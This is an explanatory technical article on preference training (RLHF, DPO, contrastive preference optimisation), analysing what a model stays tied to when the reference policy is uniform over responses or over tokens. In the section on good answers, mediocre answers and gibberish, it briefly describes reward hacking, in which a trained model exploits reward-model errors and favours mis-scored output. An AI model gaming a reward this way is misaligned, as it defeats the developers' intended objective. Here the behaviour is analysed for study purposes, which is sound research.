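# What a preference-tuned model is anchored to when the reference policy is uniform

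## How preference training uses a reference policy

Preference training is a late stage in making a chat model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which one a person or another model preferred, and adjust the language model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Most methods also penalise the model for moving away from a fixed probability distribution over answers, called the reference policy, which is usually a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage. Some methods do not use this copy. Their documentation often describes the result as training against a uniform reference, one that treats all answers alike, but it is not obvious what such a reference is or what a model trained against it remains tied to.

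### Responses as sequences of tokens

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens produced so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling program picks one, appends it and repeats the step. The vocabulary includes an end token, which has its own probability at every position, and generation stops when the program picks it. The length of a response therefore depends on the model's probabilities, just as its wording does.

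The probability of a whole response $y$, made up of tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$ with the end token last, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Products of many small numbers are awkward to compute with, so practitioners take logarithms and add:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t\mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. No term in the sum is above zero, so adding tokens cannot raise the total. If a model gives each token a probability of one half, a ten-token response has a log-probability of about −6.9 and a hundred-token response about −69.

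A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore first put it through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the log-probability of good example answers to example prompts. Preference training starts from the resulting SFT model, which is usually also the reference policy, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025). A 2024 version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for widely used training software, told users to begin with an SFT model so that the preference data would resemble what the model already tends to write.

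### From comparisons to rewards

A record that one answer beat another is not yet something to maximise. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

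$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Because only gaps matter, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt leaves every prediction unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward.

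In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network, the reward model, to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under this formula. They then train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

### The objective and its optimum

RLHF does not maximise the reward alone. Its objective is expected reward minus a penalty for distance from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

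$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy puts probability on responses that the reference makes unlikely. The coefficient β sets how heavily training penalises this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, so a policy that moves far from such text can get high scores for bad output. The penalty also keeps responses varied, whereas maximising reward alone would favour a single high-scoring answer.

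The objective has an exact solution, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it line by line. Both terms are averages over responses drawn from the policy, so they combine into one. Dividing by β and reversing the sign turns the problem into minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right].$$

Now multiply each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and add up the results over all possible responses. Call the total $Z(x)$. Dividing by it gives a set of weights that sum to one, and so a proper distribution:

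$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second part does not depend on the policy, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$. That distribution is therefore the optimum. (It has the form of Bayes' rule with the reference as the prior.)

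As a toy example of the balance, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the reference policy gives the highest probability to the response with reward 0.

| Response | Reward | Reference | Optimum, β = 10 | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.40 | under 0.001 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.39 | under 0.001 |
| C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.21 | over 0.999 |

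At a high β the optimum barely differs from the reference, while at a low β it depends almost entirely on the reward. The reference still affects the optimum at any positive β, because the odds between two responses under the optimum are their odds under the reference multiplied by $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$. If the reference makes one response a thousand times less likely than another, that response needs a reward advantage of about 6.9β to become equally likely. At β = 0.1, a common setting, that is 0.69, which corresponds to judges preferring it two to one. Whole responses can differ by much more than a thousandfold. The ten-token and hundred-token responses above differ by about 62 in log-probability, so at the same β the longer one needs a reward advantage of 6.2, which corresponds to judges preferring it about 500 times as often. A response with zero probability under the reference stays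 at zero whatever its reward.

### How DPO removes the reward model

Knowing the optimum does not make it easy to reach. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too many to enumerate, so RLHF approaches the optimum by trial: sample responses, score them, nudge the policy, repeat. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, takes a shortcut by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms of the optimum and solving for the reward gives

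$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\Big[\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big].$$

The troublesome term, $\log Z(x)$, depends only on the prompt. It is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a prediction of human preferences in terms of the policy and the reference alone. DPO trains the policy to make the recorded preferences probable under that prediction, with $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other:

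$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(h_w-h_l)\big],\qquad h_i=\beta\,\big[\log\pi(y_i\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)\big]\quad(i=w,l)$$

Training uses no reward model and generates no text. For each pair of responses, it needs four numbers, the log-probability of each response under the policy and under the reference. The quantity $h_i$, or $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for that response, is its implicit reward, which the policy's probabilities imply once the reference is fixed.

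*Direct Preference Optimization* includes a theorem that, under mild conditions and for any reference, some policy has an implicit reward that matches any given set of Bradley-Terry preferences. The choice of reference therefore affects which policy fits the preferences, but not which preferences a model can fit. Two developers with the same perfect preference data and different references would end up with the same reward gaps but different models.

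A trained model's implicit reward and its raw probabilities can rank the same responses differently. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) ran DPO on an SFT version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, with β at 0.1, and tested it on held-out preference pairs. The implicit reward ranked 71.8% of the pairs correctly. The policy's raw probabilities ranked only 49.5% correctly, which is about chance, up from 43.5% before training. The model had learned to make preferred responses more likely relative to the reference, but in many pairs not by enough to reverse the reference's ranking. With β at 0.005, the policy's raw probabilities ranked 70.4% of the pairs correctly.

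### Offline and online training

DPO in its original form is an offline method, which learns from a fixed set of pairs collected beforehand, often from other models. Online training draws fresh responses from the current policy and has a reward model, a checking program or some other judge score them. Classic RLHF is online. Lambert also describes online variants of DPO that sample new responses from the model during training and obtain new preferences on them, so the distinction between offline and online training is not the same as the one between DPO and reinforcement learning.

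The reference policy acts differently in online and offline training. Online, the KL penalty applies to text the policy generates, so if the policy drifts into strange output, the penalty rises as soon as that output is sampled. An offline loss is computed only on the responses in the dataset. It widens the margin between the preferred and rejected responses, and it can do so while both lose probability, as long as the rejected response loses more. Lambert notes that this happens in practice, and that the lost probability may go to responses that are not in the data. The reference term in DPO comes from a penalty on all possible responses, but during training it applies only to the pairs in the dataset.

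### Three things that "no reference" can mean

Researchers use the phrase for at least three changes to this machinery, and the changes do not have the same effect.

One way to train without a reference policy is to set β to zero in online training. This removes the penalty, so the objective no longer contains a reference distribution, not even a uniform one. Only the reward remains, and the policy that maximizes it puts all probability on the highest-scoring response. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a collection of settings for reproducing published methods, sets β to 0.0 in its configuration for Group Sequence Policy Optimization, an online method.

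A developer can also replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. Entropy is the average of $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. It is high when the policy spreads its probability widely, so the bonus rewards that spread. On a fixed, finite set of responses, the bonus equals a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution, up to a constant. The bonus therefore still regularises the policy, but not towards a pretrained model.

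The remaining option keeps the DPO loss and deletes the reference terms from it:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, reach this loss by setting the reference to a "uniform prior", which assigns both responses the same value, so the reference terms cancel. They were training translation models and wanted to avoid running a second model, which doubles memory use and processing time. Lambert points out that one can save the memory by computing the reference's log-probabilities once, storing them and unloading the model. Xu and colleagues also added a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred translation. Liu, Liu and Cohan prove that preference optimisation without a reference is equivalent to reinforcement learning with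 an entropy bonus. The proof concerns which policy is best under the two objectives, and offline training on fixed pairs may not reach that policy.

Removing the reference changes training from the first step. A DPO run normally starts with the policy equal to the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has the same loss, about 0.69. Suppose the preferred response in a pair has 200 tokens and the other has 100, with an average log-probability of −1 per token in each. Without the reference terms, and with β at 0.1, the margin inside $\sigma$ starts at −10 and the loss at about 10. Training then pushes the model strongly to close a gap that comes entirely from length. With the reference terms, the gap cancels because it is the same in the policy and the reference.

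Deleting the reference also differs from shrinking β, because deletion removes only the reference and leaves β at its ordinary value. According to the 2024 manual for Hugging Face's software, the reference drops out as β approaches zero. But β multiplies the policy and reference terms alike in the DPO loss. When β is small, the policy must move a long way in log-probability to produce a given margin, and the reference's own preferences matter little compared with that movement. When β is exactly zero, the loss is constant and the model learns nothing.

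TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for preference training, long had an option named `reference_free`. The *TRL documentation* describes it as implicitly using "a reference model that assigns equal probability to all responses". Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, publishes a DPO loss based on the TRL code with the same description. When the option is on, the Cerebras code sets the difference between the two reference log-probabilities to zero. Hugging Face later deprecated the option and directed users to its trainer for the method of Xu and colleagues. A newer version of the *DPO Trainer* no longer has the option, and if a user supplies no reference model, the trainer uses the model's own initial state as the reference.

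The zero in the code only requires the reference to give equal probability to the two responses in each training pair. The documentation describes a stronger assumption, that the reference gives equal probability to all responses, including one-word answers, careful essays and ten thousand tokens of noise, with no upper limit on length unless someone imposes one. This raises the question of what a model is anchored to if its reference does treat all responses as equally likely.

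## What the equations give when the reference is uniform

Suppose a prompt has exactly $N$ possible responses and the reference, $u$, gives each of them probability $1/N$. The KL penalty then separates into a constant and the policy's entropy $H(\pi)$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,u)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{1/N}=\log N-H(\pi)$$

Subtracting β times this penalty from the expected reward therefore has the same effect as adding β times the entropy:

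$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,u)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\beta H(\pi)-\beta\log N$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so training can ignore it. In the formula for the optimum, the factor $1/N$ multiplies every response equally and cancels:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(r(x,y')/\beta\big)}$$

When the reference is uniform, only the reward distinguishes one response from another. For any β, the optimal policy gives higher-reward responses higher probability, and β sets how steeply probability rises with reward.

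Reinforcement learning researchers used this objective well before anyone applied it to chat models. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov et al., 2020) describes a family of methods that set the reference to a uniform distribution over actions. In practice, this kept policies from becoming deterministic, improved exploration and made policies more robust to disturbances in the environment. The reference doesn't need to contain any information about good behaviour to provide these benefits. Tirumala and colleagues wanted a reference that did contain such information, so they trained references for simulated robots on movement patterns shared by several tasks.

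The same algebra works for any reference on a finite set, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes it as a lemma:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

A pretrained reference also supplies an entropy bonus, along with a second term that rewards the policy for responses the reference makes likely. With a uniform reference, the second term is constant. Training against a pretrained reference with reward $r$ is therefore equivalent to training against a uniform one with reward $r+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. So replacing the pretrained reference with a uniform one, while keeping β the same, in effect removes the SFT model's log-probability from the reward.

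When a policy puts all its probability on a single response $y$, the penalty under a uniform reference is $\beta\log N$, whatever $y$ is. Under a pretrained reference the penalty is $-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which is modest for a fluent answer and very large for a random string.

### From the entropy objective to the reference-free loss

The reference-free loss came from deleting two terms in DPO. It still corresponds to a sensible objective, which is not guaranteed when a loss is edited. Liu and colleagues prove the correspondence in their study of DPO's reference policies by repeating the DPO derivation with entropy in place of the KL penalty.

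They begin with the problem of maximising $\mathbb{E}[r]+\beta H(\pi)$. Dividing by β and reversing the sign, as before, turns this into minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right].$$

Let $Z(x)$ now be the sum of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over all responses, and let $\pi^*=\exp(r/\beta)/Z(x)$. The quantity to minimise is again $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

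Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log\pi^*+\beta\log Z(x)$, and $Z(x)$ cancels from the Bradley-Terry formula just as it does in DPO:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi^*(y_1\mid x)-\beta\log\pi^*(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

Choosing the policy that makes the recorded preferences most probable under this formula means minimising the DPO loss without its reference terms.

DPO comes with a theorem that the choice of reference does not limit which preferences a model can fit, and Liu and colleagues also extend it to this loss. Subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any reward function gives exactly β times the log-probability of some policy, and because the subtracted amount depends only on the prompt, every predicted preference stays the same. Without a reference, the implicit reward is $\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)$, which rises whenever the probability rises, so the reward and the probability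 always rank a pair the same way. In the DPO run on Mistral 7B described earlier, they often ranked pairs differently.

The proof does not cover all reference-free methods. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, use the same derivation to arrive at SimPO, a widely used method that divides each log-probability by the response's length in tokens and requires the preferred response to win by a fixed target margin. They note that both features are empirical additions that do not follow from the derivation. Dividing by length in effect gives responses of different lengths different values of β, and $Z(x)$ cancels only if both responses have the same β. The proof also requires $Z(x)$ to be finite, which is guaranteed for a finite set of responses but not when responses can be any length.

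### The reference as a prior

An entropy bonus prevents one serious failure, though it may look like a poor substitute for a pretrained model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) begins with the case where training maximises only reward. Expected reward is an average over the policy's responses, so moving probability from any response to a higher-scoring one raises it. It is highest only when the policy puts all its probability on the best response, or on several if they tie.

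Korbak and colleagues argue that the optimum is a single response even when the algorithm has uniform samples from every possible sequence and a reward that captures human preferences perfectly. On their account, then, neither poor exploration nor a bad reward model causes this collapse. They consider the objection that in translation or summarisation the best output for a given input may be all anyone wants. They answer that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that a model's single most likely output is often poor. They also list earlier work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code in which maximising reward made output less fluent and less varied. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the same diagnosis. It attributes the pressure to collapse to the expected-reward objective, and describes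 a KL penalty as only opposing that pressure and needing careful tuning.

With the penalty, the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference as a Bayesian prior, a distribution held before seeing evidence, and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. To make this exact, they assume that rewards are never above zero, so that $\exp(r)$ lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability. Suppose $r(y)$ is the log-probability that text $y$ is inoffensive. Write $O$ for the event that a text is inoffensive. Then, at β = 1, Bayes' rule gives

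$$P(y\mid O)=\frac{P(O\mid y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{P(O)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y))}{Z}.$$

This is the optimum of the penalised objective. It is also the distribution of texts that the original model would write, given that they are inoffensive. The training objective itself has a place in this account, as a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence:

$$\log P(O)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

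The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from the policy to the Bayesian posterior, so raising the right-hand side brings the policy closer to the posterior. Statisticians call this procedure variational inference. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) repeats the derivation to justify using reward minus KL to measure how close a trained model is to its target.

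On this reading, a uniform reference is a flat prior, and the posterior is the evidence rescaled to sum to one. (Statisticians have long disputed whether a flat prior is neutral.) Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the fluency and diversity of the original model, but a flat prior can account only for the diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that if the reference gives every option some probability, so does the optimum. A uniform reference meets that condition as well as any pretrained one, so it rules out total collapse. Fluency has to come from the term that rewards the policy for producing what the reference makes likely, and that term is constant when the reference is uniform.

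Even the protection against collapse is weak when β is small. The optimal policy depends exponentially on reward differences divided by β, so at β = 0.001 a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward response by about 22,000. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that such settings concentrate the optimum on very few responses, so optimizing the objective correctly reduces diversity. Entropy bonuses have the same weakness, according to the paper's project page. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian account offers limited guidance on choosing settings such as β.

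### A good answer, a mediocre answer and gibberish

A small example shows how the choice of reference affects the optimal policy when the reward model makes a mistake. A prompt has three possible responses. The SFT model gives a mediocre answer with probability 0.90, a good one with probability 0.09 and gibberish with probability 0.01. The reward model scores the good answer 1 and the mediocre answer 0, but mistakenly scores the gibberish 1. The table gives the optimal policy for each reference at two values of β.

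| Response | Score | SFT model | Pretrained reference, β = 1 | Uniform reference, β = 1 | Pretrained reference, β = 0.2 | Uniform reference, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Mediocre | 0 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Gibberish | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

In both settings, gibberish is exactly as likely as the good answer with the uniform reference, while the good answer is nine times as likely with the pretrained reference. The optimum multiplies the reference's odds between two responses by $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$. When the rewards are equal, this factor is 1 however small the penalty weight β is, so the reference alone sets the odds. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, uses this relation to explain reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting errors in the reward. If the reference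 gives two outputs equal probability, the trained model favours whichever one the reward model scores higher, even when that ranking is wrong. This applies to every pair of responses under a uniform reference, because all responses have equal probability.

Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the reference still matters as β approaches zero when the reward is 1 for a valid output and 0 for an invalid one. With no penalty, every distribution over valid outputs has the same maximum expected reward, so there are infinitely many optima. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches one of them, the original model conditioned on validity. In Dymetman's example, three valid outputs have probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 under the original model and 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 in the limit. A uniform reference would give each of them one third. In the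 example of the three answers, the limit is 0.90 for the good answer and 0.10 for gibberish with the pretrained reference, and 0.50 each with the uniform one.

Even the pretrained reference gives imperfect results in this example. At β = 1, the mediocre answer still has a probability of 0.77, because the SFT model gave it 0.9. Lowering β to 0.2 overcomes that preference but makes gibberish about nine times as common as before training, because the reference limits the damage from the reward model's error without correcting it.

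The numbers in the table would also be the same if the third response were not gibberish but a correct proof of an unusual kind, which the SFT model seldom writes and which deserves its score of 1. The pretrained reference would then make the good answer nine times as likely as the equally correct proof, while the uniform reference would make them equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues object to the pretrained reference because lowering β never makes a rare correct solution more likely relative to a common one. They propose raising the reward of good responses that the reference makes unlikely. In the example at β = 0.2, adding $0.2\log 9$, or about 0.44, to the third response's score would make it as likely as the good answer. This method still relies on the reward to identify good responses, so if the third response were gibberish with a mistaken score of 1, the same adjustment would promote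 the gibberish. The choice of reference therefore depends on whether the SFT model's low probability for a response indicates poor quality or only rarity.

Treating gibberish as a single response also makes the uniform reference look better than it is. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ strings of twenty tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. If $10^{18}$ of them are good answers, and the reward model now makes no mistakes, it gives every good answer the same high score and every other string the same low one. Under a uniform reference, the good answers together are as likely as all the other strings together only if the gap between the two scores is about 175β. At β = 0.1 that is 17.5, which corresponds to judges preferring the good answer about 40 million times to one. With the pretrained reference, all the gibberish together starts at 1%, no matter how many strings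 it includes. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, call the reference the base measure of the optimum, meaning the weight each response has before the reward acts on it. A uniform base measure gives every string the same weight, so nonsense gets most of the probability unless the reward is large enough to offset the number of nonsense strings. These figures describe the optimum, which training that starts from a fluent model may never approach.

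### The theorem behind CPO

Xu and colleagues set the reference to a uniform prior in contrastive preference optimisation (CPO). They justify this with a theorem relating the resulting loss to DPO with an ideal reference $\pi_w$, a policy that exactly matches the distribution of preferred responses. According to the theorem, the DPO loss with this ideal reference, plus a constant $C$, is never greater than the loss with the uniform reference. Minimising the uniform-reference loss would then lower an upper bound on the DPO loss without requiring knowledge of $\pi_w$.

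The proof is short. For one pair, write $m$ for the margin $\beta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$, so that the uniform loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Xu and colleagues take the ideal policy to give the preferred response probability 1 and the other response some probability between 0 and 1. Write $q$ for that second probability raised to the power β. The DPO loss for the pair is then $\log(1+e^{-m}/q)$, and adding $\log q$ gives

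$$\log\!\left(1+\frac{e^{-m}}{q}\right)+\log q=\log\big(q+e^{-m}\big)\le\log\big(1+e^{-m}\big),$$

because $q$ is at most 1. The constant $C$ is the average of $\log q$ over the dataset.

The problem is the assumption about probabilities. A policy's probabilities for a given prompt sum to 1, so if the preferred response has probability 1, every other response has probability 0. Then $q$ is zero and $\log q$ is minus infinity. The DPO loss is also infinite, so the left side of the theorem becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Rearranging the theorem so that the DPO loss is at most the uniform loss minus $C$ doesn't help, because $C$ is minus infinity. The bound is then plus infinity, which any loss satisfies.

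If $q$ approaches zero instead of being set to zero, the left side approaches $-m$, and the theorem reduces to $-m\le\log(1+e^{-m})$. This inequality holds for every number $m$, so it gives no information about any reference.

The ideal reference causes the same difficulty in the reinforcement learning problem from which DPO is derived. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a policy incurs an infinite penalty if it gives any probability to a response that has none under the reference. Dymetman points out that standard language models give every output some probability, so the penalty is infinite for all of them. Only $\pi_w$ itself has a finite penalty, so it is the optimum whatever the reward. The theorem is therefore meant to connect the narrowest possible reference with the broadest, a uniform reference on the same set, which rules out nothing.

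A weaker version of the theorem holds, because the algebra does not require the preferred response to have probability 1. For any reference, let $q = \left(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\right)^{\beta}$. The inequality requires only $q\le 1$, which means that the preferred response must be at least as likely as the other under the reference. If this holds for every pair, and no response in the data has zero probability, the constant is finite and the bound is valid.

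SFT models often fail this condition. Before preference training, the Mistral model that Liu and colleagues tested ranked fewer than half of the held-out pairs correctly, as did Tulu 2 7B (43.9%). For the pairs ranked incorrectly, $q$ is greater than 1 and the inequality reverses. Those pairs were chat responses, and the share may differ for the translation pairs that Xu and colleagues used. Xu and colleagues do not claim that their theorem covers an SFT reference, and they note that their choice departs from the usual practice. But developers who adopt the uniform loss give up that practice, so they cannot use a bound that excludes it to determine what they lose.

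Even a valid bound does not make the two losses interchangeable. The uniform loss flattens once $m$ is well above zero, while the DPO loss flattens once $m$ is well above $-\log q$, the reference's own margin between the two responses. If the reference ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, DPO keeps raising $m$ long after the uniform loss has nearly stopped doing so. If the reference ranks the pair wrongly, DPO stops sooner than the uniform loss.

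None of this undermines the loss as a training method, or the supervised term that accompanies it in CPO. Liu and colleagues derive the preference part of the loss without using an ideal policy. Xu and colleagues describe the uniform loss as an approximation to DPO with a better reference than the SFT model, but in the valid derivation it is the loss for a policy that maximises reward plus entropy, with no reference model of good translation.

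## Uniform over responses or uniform over tokens

A uniform reference over a fixed list of $N$ responses gives each one probability $1/N$. A language model has no fixed list, because it can stop after one token or after ten thousand, so there are two natural ways to define a uniform reference. It can be uniform over responses, giving every complete response the same weight whatever its length, or uniform over tokens, giving every token, including the end token, the same probability at every step. Papers on preference training use "uniform" for both, but the two distributions favour very different lengths and lead to different losses.

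Suppose the vocabulary has $V=50{,}000$ tokens, so $\log V$ is about 10.8. A response of $n$ tokens consists of $n-1$ choices from the 49,999 ordinary tokens, followed by the end token. So there are $(V-1)^{n-1}$ responses of length $n$, and each added token multiplies that number by 49,999.

If the reference is uniform over responses and no response may exceed $L$ tokens, the share of its weight on responses of exactly $L$ tokens is

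$$\frac{(V-1)^{L-1}}{\sum_{n=1}^{L}(V-1)^{n-1}}\approx 1-\frac{1}{V-1}\approx 99.998\%.$$

The share of the reference's weight on responses of the maximum length is the same whether the limit is 100 tokens or 100,000. Raising the limit from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 therefore moves practically all of the weight to responses of 2,000 tokens, nearly all of which are nonsense.

If the reference is uniform over tokens, a particular response of $n$ tokens has probability $V^{-n}$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. With $V = 50{,}000$, sampled text ends with probability 1/50,000 at every step, so its average length is 50,000 tokens, and only about 2% of samples have 1,000 tokens or fewer. Yet the most likely single response is the empty one, which consists of the end token alone. Any particular long response is extremely improbable, but there are so many of them that they make up nearly all samples.

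Both references assign equal probability to all responses of the same length. They differ only across lengths. The reference that is uniform over responses ignores length, while the one that is uniform over tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000, makes a response 50,000 times less likely for each token added.

### When there is no limit on length

Without a limit on length, there are infinitely many responses, so equal positive probabilities cannot sum to 1. The uniform reference over responses is then an improper distribution, a kind that statisticians have long used as a prior. It can still lead to a proper optimum, $\pi^*=\exp(r/\beta)/Z(x)$, if $Z(x)$, the sum of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over all responses, is finite. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives the general rule that scores on strings define a language model if their exponentials have a finite sum, and notes that the sum may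 diverge over infinitely many strings.

$Z(x)$ diverges when the reward is bounded. If every reward lies between −5 and 5, every term in $Z(x)$ is at least $e^{-5/\beta}$, and there are infinitely many terms. The objective, $\mathbb{E}[r]+\beta H(\pi)$, then has no maximum, because for any policy there is a better one that produces longer random text. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over all responses of $n$ tokens has entropy $(n-1)\log(V-1)$, which grows without limit with $n$, while the expected reward can fall by at most 10.

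An optimum exists only if the reward falls fast enough with length. In the simplest case the reward is $r_0-cn$, so that each token costs $c$. Grouping responses by length gives

$$Z(x)=e^{r_0/\beta}\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}(V-1)^{n-1}e^{-cn/\beta}.$$

Each term is the previous one multiplied by $(V-1)e^{-c/\beta}$. The sum is finite only if this factor is below 1, which requires $c>\beta\log(V-1)$, or about $\beta\log V$. At β = 0.1, the reward has to fall by more than 1.08 per token. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, judges would then have to prefer the shorter of two responses by about 3 to 1 if they differ by a single token, and by about 50,000 to 1 if they differ by ten.

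Raising the per-token penalty above the threshold does not produce sensible lengths either. The optimal policy's responses average six tokens at a penalty of 1.10 and fewer than two at 1.20. An average of 200 tokens requires a penalty only about 0.0005 above the threshold.

Real rewards depend on content as well as length, so the condition differs between sensible responses and nonsense. If about three tokens could sensibly come next at each position, the number of sensible responses would triple with each token. Their part of the sum would stay finite if their reward fell by more than $\beta\log 3$, or 0.11, per token. But the number of nonsense responses still grows by a factor of almost 50,000 with each token, so their reward has to keep falling by 1.08 per token. A reward model that gives all gibberish roughly the same low score does not meet this condition.

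A proper reference removes the difficulty because its probabilities sum to one, so $Z(x)$ cannot exceed $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. This bound holds for a pretrained reference and for one that is uniform over tokens.

Developers can train with the reference-free loss without noticing this problem, because $Z(x)$ cancels before anyone has to compute it. But the problem still limits which preferences the loss can represent. The loss's implicit reward is $\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)$, and the policy's probabilities must sum to one. If judges were indifferent between all responses, the policy would have to give infinitely many responses equal probability, which is impossible. DPO with a proper reference can represent the same judges with a policy equal to the reference. The theorem of Liu and colleagues that the reference-free loss can fit any Bradley-Terry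 preferences therefore needs either a limit on response length or a reward that falls fast enough.

### How the penalties change with length

On a capped set of responses, a KL penalty towards the reference that is uniform over responses amounts to an entropy bonus. For the reference that is uniform over tokens, substituting $V^{-n}$ into the KL divergence gives an extra term:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,u_{\text{tokens}})=\beta H(\pi)-\beta\log V\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[n]$$

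The policy receives the same entropy bonus but loses $\beta\log V$ for every token it produces.

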